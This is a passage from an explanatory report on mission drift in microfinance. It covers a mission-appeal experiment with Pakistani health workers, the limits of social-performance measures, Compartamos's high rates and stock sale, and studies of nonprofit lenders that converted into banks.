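The survey only weakly supports this account. It took place four years after the training, and only 17 of the 68 officers surveyed had been in the experiment. Many of the others did not handle small loans. The officers' views in 2014 may have differed from their views in 2010, and the training itself may have changed them.

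### An appeal that changed how health workers did their jobs

Khan (2025), in *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance*, found a more encouraging result in a much larger experiment with 710 community health workers in Haripur, a district in northern Pakistan. The workers, all women, are government employees who visit families at home to provide basic care, especially to mothers and young children. Each should visit about 156 households every month. They earn a fixed salary of about 17,500 rupees, have little prospect of promotion and almost never lose their jobs. Workers who received no extra training or bonus reached only 35 percent of their households in a typical month.

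In the experiment, 267 workers attended three monthly sessions about the health program's mission. They wrote down what they thought the mission was, then watched a video in which the head of the district's health department said that no mother or child should go without basic health services. A facilitator asked how this matched their own views and, in later sessions, how it related to their experiences at work. Each session ended with refresher training in basic care. Another 177 workers received only the refresher training, so Khan could check whether any meeting would have had the same effect.

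A further 89 workers could earn a 25-rupee bonus for each household they visited above their usual number, up to 500 rupees a month, or 2.9 percent of their salary. Another 89 got both the bonus and the mission sessions, and the last 89 got nothing. Each month, surveyors asked ten randomly chosen households in every worker's area whether she had visited and what she had done, so Khan did not have to rely on the workers' own reports to count visits.

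The table gives the main results from the 2023 working paper, in which Khan compares each group with the workers who got nothing.

| Outcome | No change | Mission sessions | Bonus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households visited in a month | 35.3% | +5.7 points | +9.7 points | +7.1 points |
| Visits to pregnant women that included a checkup | 35.9% | +6.0 points | +0.7 points | +5.6 points |
| Visits that included tuberculosis screening | 36.0% | +5.0 points | 0.0 points | +4.5 points |
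| Vaccination camps organized in three months | 5.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

The mission sessions increased visits and improved the care workers gave during them, although nobody paid workers for either. The refresher training alone had no clear effect on visits. The bonus raised visits the most but did not clearly change what happened during them.

The effects on vaccination camps are less certain than the others, but families' survey answers about their children's vaccinations are consistent with them. Where workers got nothing, 89 percent of children were vaccinated on time. The share was about 4 percentage points higher where workers had the mission sessions and 6 points higher where they had both the sessions and the bonus. Parents also reported less diarrhea in their children in all three treatment groups. Khan treats that result as suggestive because the survey did not use the standard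 medical definition.

Workers who got both the bonus and the mission sessions made fewer visits than those who got only the bonus, and so gave up money. Khan attributes this to how they divided their time. Both groups worked about 15 minutes longer each day, but those who attended the sessions spent more time on visits to mothers and children and walked to more distant homes. Stressing the mission therefore cut the bonus's effect on visits by about a quarter and shifted some effort to work that earned no bonus.

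The bonus did not displace the mission, however. Workers can examine a child or screen for tuberculosis only if they visit the home, so more visits meant more care even when the typical visit was no better. In the online appendix, Khan reports an index of these tasks for all households, including those no one visited. The index rose by 0.19 standard deviations with the bonus, 0.17 with both treatments and 0.13 with the mission sessions alone. Paying for visits thus had a helpful spillover, unlike NRSP's bonus for loans and prompt repayment, which had a harmful one.

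The effect of the mission sessions also lasted longer than that of the bonus. In the month after the experiment ended, workers who had attended the sessions without a bonus were still 5.1 percentage points more likely to visit a household. The increase was 2.9 points for workers who got only the bonus and 2.1 points for those who got both, and neither was clearly different from zero. This might suggest that the bonus did lasting damage to the motivation of workers who got both.

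Another result points against that reading. A year later, Khan's team asked workers whether they would volunteer to list households with pregnant women or children. About 61 percent of those who had received nothing in the experiment agreed. The share was 10.5 percentage points higher among workers who had attended only the mission sessions and 13.5 points higher among those who had also received the bonus.

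Khan found little sign that workers were simply responding to pressure. One-on-one sessions worked about as well as group sessions. Workers who attended did not feel more closely monitored than others, but they were more likely to say that the mission matched their own thinking. The sessions also cost less than the bonus, at about 39 rupees per extra visit compared with 74. More than half of the bonus's cost was for independently checking the number of visits.

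### Why an appeal might work in one job and fail in another

No experiment has tested why the mission appeal failed at the Philippine banks and worked in Haripur, so every explanation is partly conjecture.

The difference in pay is the most plausible explanation. The bank officers' bonuses depended on repayment, and if their views in 2010 resembled the later survey answers, they thought poor borrowers put those bonuses at risk. Most of the health workers who attended mission sessions had only a fixed salary, and the others earned a bonus for visits, which also served the mission. The NRSP experiment supports this explanation because it showed directly that paying staff for loans could damage a mission they still endorsed. But Khan's bonus was small and rewarded useful work, so the Haripur results cannot show whether an appeal to the mission would still work alongside a large bonus that conflicted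 with it.

The staff may also have differed, since people who choose a bank job may care less about helping the poor than people who choose community health work. In *No margin, no mission?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack studied people whom a public health organization had recruited to promote HIV prevention and sell condoms. Both financial and nonfinancial rewards worked better on those with stronger prosocial motivation. If appeals to a mission work the same way, bank officers would respond to them less than community health workers would. In Haripur, though, workers who had scored higher on public service motivation beforehand did not clearly respond more to the mission sessions than their colleagues.

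The bank officers heard their appeal as part of training on new software, with some reinforcement from branch managers. The health workers discussed theirs in three sessions, after a message from the head of their department. More discussion may explain the difference in results, but Khan did not vary the number of sessions.

The health workers were also asked to do something easier. They already knew which households to visit and how to do a checkup. A bank officer had to find new poor customers who wanted a loan, and could use the ten questions to tell who was poor only after people had applied. Even an officer persuaded by the appeal might not have known how to find such customers.

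A lender could separate the effect of pay from these other differences by giving all its loan officers the same mission sessions and randomly assigning half to flat pay and half to a bonus for repayment. If conflicting pay makes appeals fail, the officers on flat pay should bring in more poor borrowers than those on the bonus.

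## How a lender's social mission is measured

The Philippine banks set monthly targets for new loans and late payments, and borrowers repaid weekly, so a manager could soon see when a loan was going wrong. A target for the social mission would have been hard to check because many poor people work in the informal economy, where income is difficult to measure, as Karlan and colleagues note. The benefit of a loan is even harder to measure because it is the difference between what a borrower earns with the loan and what they would have earned without it, and nobody can observe both.

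Lenders have come under pressure to produce figures on their social mission. *Combining Social and Financial Performance* (2011) reports that the publicity after Yunus and Grameen Bank won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2006 led critics to demand evidence that microfinance reduced poverty. Governments in countries such as Bolivia and Benin began to oppose lenders and consider caps on interest rates. Most of the figures lenders now report describe whom they reach rather than what happens to those people afterward.

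### Average loan size

Average loan size is the total that borrowers owe divided by the number of borrowers. In *The Relationship Between Microfinance Mission Drift and Financial Returns to Stakeholders*, Serrano-Cinca, Fuertes-Callén and Cuéllar-Fernández (2022) measured drift at 534 lenders by average loan size, adjusted for national income, and by the share of borrowers who were women. They acknowledged doubts about both measures. In support of loan size, they cited a 2019 comparison of lenders' mission statements with their practices, in which Mersland and colleagues found that lenders claiming to fight poverty made significantly smaller loans.

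A change in the average loan is much harder to interpret. Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers who owe $150 each, and five years later its average loan is $300. The same 1,000 people may now owe $300 each, or the lender may have kept 600 of them at $150 and replaced the other 400 with better-off customers who owe $525 each.

| Five years later | Same clients borrow more | Poor clients replaced |
|---|---|---|
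| Borrowers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total owed | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Average loan | $300 | $300 |
| Original borrowers who remain | 1,000 | 600 |
| Average first loan to new borrowers | No new borrowers | $525 |
| Median loan | $300 | $150 |

The first three rows are the same in both cases, and outsiders can often see only those rows. The median differs here, but it does not reliably distinguish the two cases. If the lender had replaced 600 borrowers with people who borrow $400, the median would have been $400.

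To distinguish the two cases, the lender needs records that follow each borrower over time and show how poor each was when taking out a first loan. If new borrowers start out as poor as earlier ones did, the larger average loan probably comes from clients who stayed and borrowed more. The lender also needs to know why people left, since some may have stopped borrowing because they no longer needed to.

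Inflation complicates the comparison further. Andrée Simon of FINCA, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, cites figures from the data platform ATLAS to answer critics who say that microloans are growing rapidly. Over five years, loan sizes rose 64 percent while prices rose 116 percent, so the average loan shrank by about a quarter in real terms. This does not show that lenders were reaching poorer people, because the average also falls when a lender gives the same clients less than they need. Simon adds that many FINCA borrowers find their loans too small.

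A lender can lower its average loan size without reaching any more poor borrowers, by starting better-off customers on small loans or by registering half of a large loan in a relative's name.

### Women borrowers

The share of borrowers who are women is just as easy to measure. Many lenders aim to empower women, and researchers use the share as a rough sign of how poor borrowers are. The share reflects stated missions to some extent. In the 2019 comparison, women made up 80.5 percent of borrowers at lenders whose mission statements focused on women. The median share in the ATLAS data for 2023 to 2025 was 54 percent.

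The share of borrowers who are women shows whose name is on the loan but not who controls the money. A wife can sign for a loan that her husband spends, and a loan officer who needs more women borrowers can encourage this. The share also leaves out the terms of the loan. Serrano-Cinca and colleagues cite studies in which women paid higher interest rates than men even though they were no riskier. A lender that charges women more could raise both its share of women borrowers and its income by lending to more women.

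Lending to women does not necessarily empower them either. J-PAL, a research center that runs and reviews randomized trials, reports that traditional microcredit did not increase women's empowerment on average, even though the vast majority of products target women. Duvendack, Anda Leon and Filopoulos (2026), in *The impact of credit and savings interventions on women's economic empowerment*, pooled earlier studies and concluded that credit and savings programs are not enough by themselves, suggesting that skills training, education about women's rights and stronger social networks may matter more. Many of the pooled studies had a risk of bias, so this explanation is tentative. If it is right, a lender that cut its training program could keep the same share of women among its borrowers while losing the part of its work that helped them.

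### Ten questions about poverty

The Poverty Probability Index (PPI) measures poverty more directly, and the ten questions that the two Philippine banks added to their loan applications come from it. The Grameen Foundation developed the index in 2006, and organizations in 45 countries now use it. Each country has its own set of questions. Each answer earns points, and statisticians use a national household survey to estimate how likely a household with a given total is to be poor.

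The result is a probability, so it works better for groups than for individuals. If 200 clients each have a 30 percent chance of being poor, about 60 of them probably are, but the lender doesn't know which 60. If a lender scores everyone at their first loan, it can check whether new clients are richer than earlier ones were when they joined, which the average loan size cannot show.

The index is less useful for tracking whether a client's life improves. A family that buys a television with borrowed money may get a better score while it falls deeper into debt. Scores also become less accurate as the national survey gets older, because having a television or a tin roof stops distinguishing poor households from others.

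Loan officers usually ask the questions themselves, so they can easily cheat if their pay depends on the answers. An officer who gets a bonus for poor clients can leave out a television to make a household seem poorer than it is. Karlan and colleagues suggest that managers might include social results in staff evaluations, but a lender that uses PPI scores this way would need someone else to revisit a sample of homes and check the answers.

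### Social ratings

In a social rating, a specialist agency visits the lender, interviews managers, staff and some clients, and grades the lender. The agency considers, for example, whether the lender has a clear mission, explains its prices and handles complaints fairly. A rating therefore covers parts of the mission that loan records leave out, including how staff treat borrowers who fall behind on repayments.

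In a short visit, the agency can check mostly policies and procedures, and a lender can have an excellent complaints policy that few borrowers know about. The lender usually commissions the rating and knows when the visit will be, so it has time to tidy its files and choose which branches to show. It can also choose not to disclose a poor grade.

*Combining Social and Financial Performance* concluded that the two are compatible. According to the paper, services that suit clients help a lender keep them, and treating clients responsibly improves productivity and repayment. Effects like these let a mission survive a reward for revenue. But the finding is stronger for good service than for reaching the poorest, since a lender can treat its clients well while serving few poor people.

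### Reaching the poor and helping them

A lender could do well on all of these measures even if its loans did nothing for the people who took them. Many lenders therefore ask their customers whether the loans help. FINCA polled nearly 8,000 customers in 2026, and Simon reports that 73 percent said its services had improved their financial well-being, while 3 percent said they were worse off.

Customers know things about their lives that a lender's records do not contain, but they cannot know how they would have done without the loan. Suppose a stallholder's monthly income rises from $100 to $110 after she borrows, while the income of similar stallholders who did not borrow rises from $100 to $115. She can truthfully say that she is better off, although the loan may have cost her $5 a month. A survey of current customers also misses people who defaulted or left. Those who remain may want another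 loan and hesitate to complain to the company that decides whether they get one. A lender can also improve its survey results by choosing when to ask, for instance just after a harvest.

Randomized trials supply the missing comparison by offering loans to a randomly chosen set of people or places and not to others. In 2015 an economics journal published six such trials together, from Bosnia, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco. Their average effects were modest at best. *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (Meager, 2019) combined data from seven trials and found that the effect on household businesses and consumption was unlikely to be transformative and might be negligible. J-PAL's review reports no average increase in household income or in spending on children's schooling. It also reports no sign of the widespread harm that critics had feared, and says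 that microcredit gives households more freedom in managing their money.

An average near zero could mean that loans do almost nothing for anyone, or that they help some people and hurt others. Fava (2024), in *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects*, found evidence of both gains and losses in five trials that randomized individual borrowers. The method starts from a simple comparison. If 40 percent of households offered a loan have incomes below $5,000, compared with 30 percent of those not offered one, the loan must have left at least 10 percent of households below a line they would otherwise have cleared. More generally, the share of households whose income fell because of the loan is at least

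max over *t* of [F₁(t) − F₀(t)],

where F₁(t) and F₀(t) are the shares with incomes of *t* or less, with and without the offer.

This minimum is often close to zero because incomes vary so much for other reasons. Fava uses what researchers knew about each household before the trial to predict its income, then compares the gaps between actual and predicted incomes. Subtracting the same prediction from a household's two possible incomes leaves the difference between them unchanged but removes much of the unrelated variation. In Egypt, this raised the estimated minimum share of households that lost income from 0.9 percent to 26 percent.

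| Trial | Lost income (at least) | Gained income (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Egypt | 26.0% | 21.3% |
| Philippines, 2006 | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Philippines, 2010 | 14.5% | 26.1% |
| South Africa | 2.8% | 12.4% |

The Egyptian trial compared a larger loan with a smaller one, while the others compared a loan offer with no offer. The South African minimum for losses and the 2006 Philippine minimum for gains are the least certain, since estimates that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty if the true minimum were zero. Fava also cautions that the losses may be small. Some could come from sensible investments that failed. Even so, the figures make it hard to treat FINCA's 3 percent as a measure of harm, although its customers were answering a broader question than whether their income had fallen.

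Some programs do much better than average. Cai, Park and Wang (2025) ran a randomized trial of a government-led program in poor rural areas of China and found that it significantly raised household income and reduced poverty. They suggest several possible reasons, including lower interest rates, repayment in one lump sum and larger loans. Larger loans complicate the use of average loan size to detect drift, because a lender that copied the program might appear to be abandoning the poor. CGAP's *Opening the Black Box on the Impact of Inclusive Credit* (2026), which draws on 405 studies, starts from this variation in results and examines which borrowers gain, from which products and under what conditions, rather than whether credit works in general.

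Defenders of microfinance object that trials miss some of its benefits. A commentary in Project Syndicate argues that a family with a water pump or a solar panel can better withstand a bad harvest or an illness, and that an 18-month trial may not capture this. The economist Jing Cai said on a VoxDev podcast that trials also reveal less about people who have borrowed for years, because researchers can randomize only where lenders are expanding to new places or new borrowers.

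These are good reasons to run longer trials and to measure more than income. They are weaker reasons to rely on customer surveys, which have no comparison group. Researchers can ask the same questions of people who were randomly offered a loan and people who were not. An experiment in Nigeria did this with questions about depression and life satisfaction, and found that digital loans considerably improved the well-being of customers the lender would normally have refused.

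### Predicting profit and predicting benefit

Machine learning gives lenders a new way to choose borrowers, which makes the gap between the two kinds of measurement more important. Athey, Fava and colleagues (2026), in *Profits and Social Impacts*, studied data from South Africa, the Philippines and Bosnia, where lenders had approved at random some applicants who were close to the cutoff for approval. The researchers trained models to predict the profit on each loan from what the lender knew about the applicant. They then calculated what would have happened if each lender had approved only the third of applicants with the highest predicted profit.

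Altiorem's *Profits and social impacts*, a summary of the study, reports an increase in profit margin of 7.4 percentage points in South Africa and 8.6 points in the Philippines. In Bosnia, the models could not reliably identify the most profitable applicants. Selecting applicants for profit would also have included fewer women, fewer people with little education and fewer people on low incomes.

Whether it would have helped borrowers is unclear. The estimated income gains were 18 percent in South Africa and 47 percent in the Philippines, but the standard errors were 31 and 37 points. The South African estimate is compatible with anything from a 43 percent fall to a 79 percent rise. Athey and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about income. The profitable borrowers may also have been the ones who gained most, in which case the lender would have reached fewer poor people but done more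 good for those it reached.

A lender could limit the exclusion by dividing applicants into five income groups and approving the most profitable third of each. This would have reduced the profit gain to 3.6 points in South Africa and 5.5 points in the Philippines. The average gain across all three countries would have fallen from 4.8 to 2.5 points, so keeping a similar mix of incomes would have cost about half the extra profit.

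According to Altiorem, the findings indicate that lenders can predict profit more easily than benefit with the data they have now, so better algorithms are likely to improve predictions of profit first. A lender could adopt these algorithms without changing its values and still serve fewer poor people, because it would know precisely what each borrower cost it but only vaguely what each gained. Altiorem adds that regulators or mission-driven investors may have to enforce social targets as more lenders select borrowers this way. The evidence so far comes from calculations on past loans, and no lender in the study used the models to select borrowers.

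The order is not inevitable, however. *Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* (2023) used the data on 1,618 customers from the Nigerian experiment to predict both profit and well-being. Its method approves a customer when

(1 − α)p + αw ≥ 0,

where *p* is the predicted profit, *w* is the predicted change in well-being and α is the weight on well-being. With α at 0.1, the lender would give up 0.1 percent of its profit for an 11 percent gain in average well-being. Raising α to 0.5 would cut profit by a further 27 percent and nearly quadruple the average gain in well-being.

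These results cover one lender and three months, and the profit figures leave out the lender's fixed costs. The percentages are also hard to interpret because average well-being fell under the most profitable policy. The calculation was possible only because the lender had approved some customers at random and researchers later interviewed them. A lender gets repayment data from every loan it makes, but measuring how much customers benefit requires an experiment and a budget for interviews.

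## What changed when nonprofit lenders became companies

More than 200 microfinance lenders have followed BancoSol and turned from nonprofits into banks, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. In such a conversion, the nonprofit moves its lending into a company with shareholders, usually supervised by a banking regulator, and may keep some of the shares. Shareholders can see the company's profit in its accounts every quarter, but its benefit to borrowers is as hard to measure as before. Within microfinance, revenue should therefore be most likely to displace the mission at lenders that have converted.

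### Compartamos, from nonprofit to stock exchange

Compartamos began in 1990 as a nonprofit that made tiny loans to poor and lower-income women, mainly in rural Mexico. Donors gave it between $4 million and $6 million over its first ten years. By 2000 it had 60,000 borrowers and wanted to grow faster than donations allowed, so it joined other investors in setting up a for-profit finance company with about $6 million of capital.

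From 2002 the company sold about $70 million of bonds on the Mexican market. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for private business, partly guaranteed most of them. The company also borrowed about $65 million from banks and other commercial lenders. It obtained a banking license in June 2006 and had 616,000 borrowers by the end of that year. Most of these figures come from a 2007 CGAP account that *What Would Leland Stanford Do?* (Lewis, 2007) quotes at length.

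In 2005 the company earned about 86 percent a year in interest on its loans. *To whom should we be fair?* (Ashta and Hudon, 2009) points out that borrowers paid almost 100 percent once sales tax was included. The average loan in 2006 was about $450. Someone who owed that much for a full year at 86 percent would have paid $387 in interest before tax, compared with about $140 at 31 percent, the worldwide average that Lewis (2008) cites.

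These prices made the company highly profitable. Return on equity, which is profit as a share of the owners' capital, averaged over 53 percent a year after 2000, compared with 7.5 percent for microfinance lenders elsewhere. The owners left more than 80 percent of the profit in the company, and the book value of their $6 million stake reached $126 million by the end of 2006.

On April 20, 2007, the owners sold 30 percent of their shares on the stock exchange for about $450 million, or twelve times book value. This price valued the whole company at over $1.5 billion, as if the original $6 million had doubled every year for eight years. The company issued no new shares, so it received none of the money. According to CGAP, most buyers were mainstream fund managers rather than socially minded investors.

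| Owner | Share before the sale | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Compartamos AC, the founding nonprofit | 39.2% | Over $100 million |
| ACCION, a US nonprofit network | 18.1% | About $135 million |
| IFC | 10.6% | About $40 million |
| Directors and managers | 23.7% | Over $150 million, with the private investors |
| Other private Mexican investors | 8.5% | Included above |

The first three owners all had a social purpose, and they held about 68 percent of the shares between them while the company was charging 86 percent interest. Aid money had paid for most of the founding nonprofit's stake, as CGAP (2007) acknowledged. By voting together, the three owners could have lowered the rate.

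Ashta and Hudon attribute this failure partly to the long chain between donors and borrowers. Aid agencies wanted to raise poor people's standard of living. They funded a nonprofit that tried to do this through credit, and the nonprofit then invested in a company whose job was to provide credit without losing money. Each organization had a narrower task than the one before it. The donors also lost most of their influence after making their grants, because the company no longer needed grants.

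Compartamos's social owners also had good uses for the profit. The founding nonprofit planned to spend its proceeds mainly on health and nutrition for poor Mexicans, and ACCION planned to support lenders around the world. Both could therefore advance their missions with money from Compartamos's borrowers.

Drift in microfinance usually means leaving poor customers for richer ones, and Compartamos did not do this. Its average loan in 2006 was about 6 percent of Mexican income per person, which Ashta and Hudon take as a sign that it served poorer people than many of its competitors did. The dispute was about how much a lender with a social mission should charge the people it reaches, so a researcher who looked only at loan size would have found no problem.

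### Whether profit paid for growth

The stock sale reportedly shocked Muhammad Yunus. NextBillion's *Poor people, rich returns* quotes him as arguing that microfinance should be protecting poor people from moneylenders, "not creating new ones." Chuck Waterfield, who supplied software to microfinance lenders, accused the company of "monopolistic exploitation of the poor."

Defenders of Compartamos replied that its profits had allowed it to reach far more people. The number of borrowers grew by 24 percent a year from 1996 to 2000, then by 46 percent a year until 2006. If it had kept growing at the earlier rate, it would have had about 218,000 borrowers at the end of 2006 instead of 616,000. Retained profits supplied about $120 million of the capital for this growth. They probably also helped the company raise the other $135 million, since banks and bond buyers prefer to lend to profitable companies.

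This argument is serious and appeals to the same mission as the criticism. Yunus was thinking of the borrowers paying the interest, and the defenders of people who could not yet get a loan. Ashta and Hudon describe the policy as favoring shareholders and, to a lesser extent, staff and future borrowers at the expense of current borrowers. A woman who borrowed in 2002 helped pay for the branch that served someone else in 2006, and she may have stopped borrowing before prices came down.

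The argument does not apply to the sale itself, which raised no money for new loans. CGAP expected the sale to help the poor indirectly by making investors more willing to fund other lenders. But CGAP and ACCION, which defended the sale within two months, had both helped finance the company. Lewis had an opposing interest as the head of an organization that favored lenders with lower rates.

Some defenders also expected high profits to attract competitors, who would push prices down. Lewis doubted this, citing an earlier CGAP paper that found interest rates had stayed high in some countries with competitive microfinance markets.

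Carlos Danel, the company's joint chief executive, told BusinessWeek's *Online Extra* that rates had fallen by 30 percent in six years as the company became more efficient. It was also trying slightly lower rates in selected regions. A regional manager with 5,600 borrowers thought that cutting the monthly rate by one percentage point would let him lend to 1,000 more people.

### Lower rates in eighty regions

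In *Long-Run Price Elasticities of Demand for Credit*, Karlan and Zinman (2019) tested this idea using interest rates that varied at random across 80 regions of Mexico for 29 months. Apart from chance differences, the regions therefore differed only in the price of a loan.

The elasticity of borrowing, meaning the percentage change in borrowing for each 1 percent change in the interest rate, was −1.1 in the first year and −2.9 in the third. If the rate falls by a tenth, from 80 to 72 percent, customers borrow about 11 percent more in the first year, so interest income hardly changes (0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1). By the third year they borrow about 29 percent more, and interest income is about 16 percent higher (0.9 × 1.29 ≈ 1.16).

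The company also had to pay for making the extra loans, so profit could not rise as much as income. Karlan and Zinman found that profit increased from the second year, though the estimate was imprecise. An earlier version of their paper (2013) described profit as unchanged. Either way, the company could charge less and lend more without reducing its profit. Karlan and Zinman concluded that lower rates had served both its social and financial goals. They found no sign that the extra loans replaced loans from other lenders, although they could not measure this precisely.

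The timing of the gains may help explain why prices had stayed high. A manager who judged a rate cut by its first year would have seen little benefit. Other lenders did not lower their rates in response, which supports Lewis's doubts about relying on competition to protect borrowers.

The experiment weakens the claim that Compartamos needed such high rates to grow, but it does not show what the company should have done in 2001. By the time of the experiment, Compartamos was a bank with ready access to funds, so it could meet the extra demand. A small finance company short of capital might have had to turn new customers away, and lower profits would have left it with less to lend the next year.

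### Compartamos since the sale

Prices eventually fell. Ashta and Hudon say the controversy over the sale forced the managers to make the first cuts. The company has since renamed itself Gentera and expanded into Peru. For 2025, Gentera (2026) reported 4.6 million borrowers and a yield of 56.3 percent on its loans in the last quarter. The Mexican bank held 66 percent of the loans and earned 73 percent of the interest, which implies that its yield was a little over 60 percent, down from 86 percent in 2005.

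Gentera remains very profitable. Its return on equity was 24.9 percent in 2025, and its net income reached a record 8,520 million pesos. The Rio Times' *Gentera Profit Up 8.6% as Bad Loans Rise* (2026) put its profit for the third quarter of 2026 at $126 million. Gentera also earns fees from customers on top of interest, mostly from insurance. These brought in a net 6,117 million pesos in 2025, almost a third more than the year before.

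The argument that profit funds growth covers less of this profit than it used to. Before the stock sale, owners took less than 20 percent of the profit in dividends. In February 2026, Gentera's board proposed paying out up to 45 percent. The company is still growing quickly, but under this policy much more of the interest borrowers pay would go to shareholders.

The Mexican bank's clientele may also be changing. Loans to groups, its original method, fell from 65 to 59 percent of its lending during 2025, while its loans to individuals grew by a third. Group loans tend to be much smaller. In Mersland and Strøm's data from lenders around the world, loans averaged $177 for village banks, $401 for small groups and $1,134 for individuals. One year of figures cannot establish drift, since many of the individual borrowers may have started in groups and moved on to bigger loans.

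### Loan sizes across the whole field

Compartamos went from a nonprofit to a highly profitable company and kept lending to poor people, though its interest rates divided the microfinance field. Because this is only one case, researchers have compared many lenders to try to find out what usually happens.

Mersland and Strøm studied 379 lenders in 74 countries between 1998 and 2008, using figures from independent rating agencies, which they trusted more than lenders' own reports. Average loans did not grow, even though income per person in developing countries roughly doubled over the same period. Larger loans would have been a sign that the field as a whole was drifting from its mission. Older lenders did not make larger loans than younger ones, and lending to groups and in rural areas increased. Lenders did become less likely to favor women, the only measure that moved as critics expected.

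Mersland and Strøm then asked why some lenders make larger loans than others. Their starting point is that the margin on a loan has to cover the cost of serving the client and whatever profit the lender wants. Leaving out deposits and risk, this gives

average loan = (cost per client + profit per client) / margin per dollar lent.

Suppose a lender earns a margin of 30 cents per dollar lent and spends $60 on each client. To make a profit of $15 per client, it needs an average loan of $250. To make $30, it needs an average loan of $300. If it cuts its costs to $45 per client, it can make the $15 profit with an average loan of $200.

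In Mersland and Strøm's data, lenders with higher costs or profits per client made larger loans, and the link with costs was about one and a half times as strong as the link with profit. They concluded that the pursuit of profit pushes lenders toward better-off clients, but that growing efficiency had offset the effect. Larger loans also take more work and earn more, so some of the link could come from loan size affecting costs and profits. They tried to allow for this by using each lender's earlier results and conditions in its country, though they admit that the country measures were weak.

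They did not examine what happened when a nonprofit became a company, but they called for rigorous studies of such conversions and hoped to work on the question themselves.

### Lenders before and after conversion

In *From NGOs to banks*, D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues (2016) studied the effects of conversion using data on 66 converted lenders from 1993 to 2011. Converted lenders, including Compartamos and India's Bandhan and SKS, served almost a quarter of the global market by 2010.

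A simple comparison of the years before and after conversion would be misleading, because interest rates and costs were already falling. D'Espallier and colleagues therefore predicted how each lender would have done if it had stayed a nonprofit. They based the prediction on its size, age and number of borrowers, on national income, and on general trends, using only data from before conversions. The estimated effect in each year is

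actual result − predicted result without conversion.

If a lender charged 40 percent before it converted, and the model predicts 37 percent for three years later, an actual rate of 33 percent that year counts as an effect of −4 percentage points. D'Espallier and colleagues averaged these differences over the seven years after conversion.

| Measure | Average before | Average after | Estimated effect of conversion |
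|---|---|---|---|
| Yield on loans | 39.5% | 33.6% | −3.9 points |
| Operating cost ratio | 31.1% | 21.8% | −1.1 points |
| Average loan | $566 | $1,368 | Not estimated |
| Number of depositors | 8,241 | 53,117 | Not estimated |

Converted lenders therefore seem to have become cheaper, contrary to what the early history of Compartamos might suggest. But their average loan more than doubled, and it also rose as a share of national income per person. It jumped in the year of conversion and the year after, which makes a link with conversion more likely. However, D'Espallier and colleagues reported only the change in loan size between the two periods and did not compare it with a prediction, so conversion may not explain the whole increase.

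Wagenaar (2012), in *Institutional transformation and mission drift in microfinance*, studied a much larger set of 1,558 lenders in 102 countries, using data from 1996 to 2010. Only 59 were nonprofits that had converted, and 16 of those kept their nonprofit status in a new legal form.

| Type of lender | Average loan as a share of national income per person | Women among borrowers |
|---|---|---|
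| Unconverted nonprofit agency | 34% | 77% |
| Converted, still nonprofit | 40% | 72% |
| Converted to for-profit | 51% | 73% |
| For-profit finance company | 88% | 63% |
| Bank | 251% | 54% |

Wagenaar compared converted lenders with their own earlier results and with nonprofits that had not converted, adjusting for size, age and other differences. In both comparisons, loans were larger after conversion, but only among lenders that became for-profit. Lenders that changed their legal form but stayed nonprofit showed no clear increase, which suggests that the reorganization alone was not responsible.

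The share of women fell by about 4 percentage points compared with other nonprofits and by about 3 points compared with the lenders' own earlier levels. Wagenaar could not link the 3-point fall to for-profit status in particular. The decline was smaller in countries with greater gender inequality, perhaps because lenders there cared more about reaching women.

Even the result for loan size may not be due to the profit motive. Most lenders that become for-profit also come under a banking regulator, and Wagenaar had no data on when this happened. Earlier research by Cull and colleagues found that lenders subject to regular inspections made larger loans and served fewer women. Inspections cost money, so a converted lender might turn to larger loans just to avoid a loss.

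The most recent of these studies, *Impact of the Increasing Adoption of a Commercial Approach on Microfinance Institutions* (2026), covers 2,102 lenders in 114 countries, though each estimate uses only about 1,100 to 1,400 of them and the data end in 2016. It found that for-profit lenders had more borrowers and larger loans than nonprofits, but did not have clearly higher returns on assets or cover their costs better.

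The larger loans are weaker evidence of mission drift than the paper claims. For-profit lenders' average loans were larger by 36 percent of national income per person. After adjusting for other differences, the paper estimates the gap at 138 percent, almost four times as much, with a margin of error that includes zero. An estimate this large and uncertain is a poor guide to the true size of the difference.

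### Why the studies disagree

The findings can be partly reconciled, because average loan size across the field can hold steady while the lenders that convert move toward larger loans. Mersland and Strøm asked whether loans were growing across the field, and converted lenders made up less than 4 percent of the lenders in Wagenaar's data. If 4 percent of lenders double their average loan and the rest change nothing, the average across lenders rises by only about 4 percent. A few new lenders with very small loans could offset that increase completely.

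It is harder to know whether conversion causes that move, because lenders choose whether to convert. Those that convert may already be growing quickly or working in places where incomes are rising. None of the converted nonprofits in Wagenaar's data were in Africa, while 20 were in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. In some countries, regulators press a lender to convert once it has grown large enough to threaten the rest of the sector. NRSP, the Pakistani nonprofit from the bonus experiment, converted because it wanted to use its customers' savings as a source of funds. Its chief executive, Rashid Bajwa, called conversion "a need, not a choice" because, he said, commercial banks charged NRSP up to 18 percent.

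An invented example shows how much this can distort the results. A nonprofit in a booming city converts when its average loan is $300, and five years later the average is $600. The average would have reached $550 without conversion because its customers' businesses are growing, but nobody can observe that. A similar nonprofit in a poor rural area has not converted, and its average loan is still $200.

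| What a researcher compares with the $600 | Comparison figure | Apparent effect of conversion |
|---|---|---|
| The unconverted rural lender | $200 | $400 |
| The same lender before conversion | $300 | $300 |
| A projection from the same lender's past growth | $400 | $200 |
| What would really have happened | $550 | $50 |

The 2026 paper's basic comparison, between for-profit and nonprofit lenders, is closest to the first row. Many of the for-profit lenders were companies from the start, and a company that never promised to serve the poorest cannot have drifted from that mission. The paper uses a statistical method that draws on lenders' earlier results to reduce this problem, but it still measures profit status rather than conversion. Wagenaar also found that the industry's public database listed only each lender's current status, so a converted nonprofit appeared as for-profit even in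 the years before it converted. The 2026 paper took profit status from the same database and may contain the same error.

Wagenaar's method controls for differences between lenders that stay the same over time, such as location in a poor region, but not for a boom that arrives around the time of conversion. D'Espallier and colleagues face the same problem in their projections, and they had no unconverted lenders to compare with.

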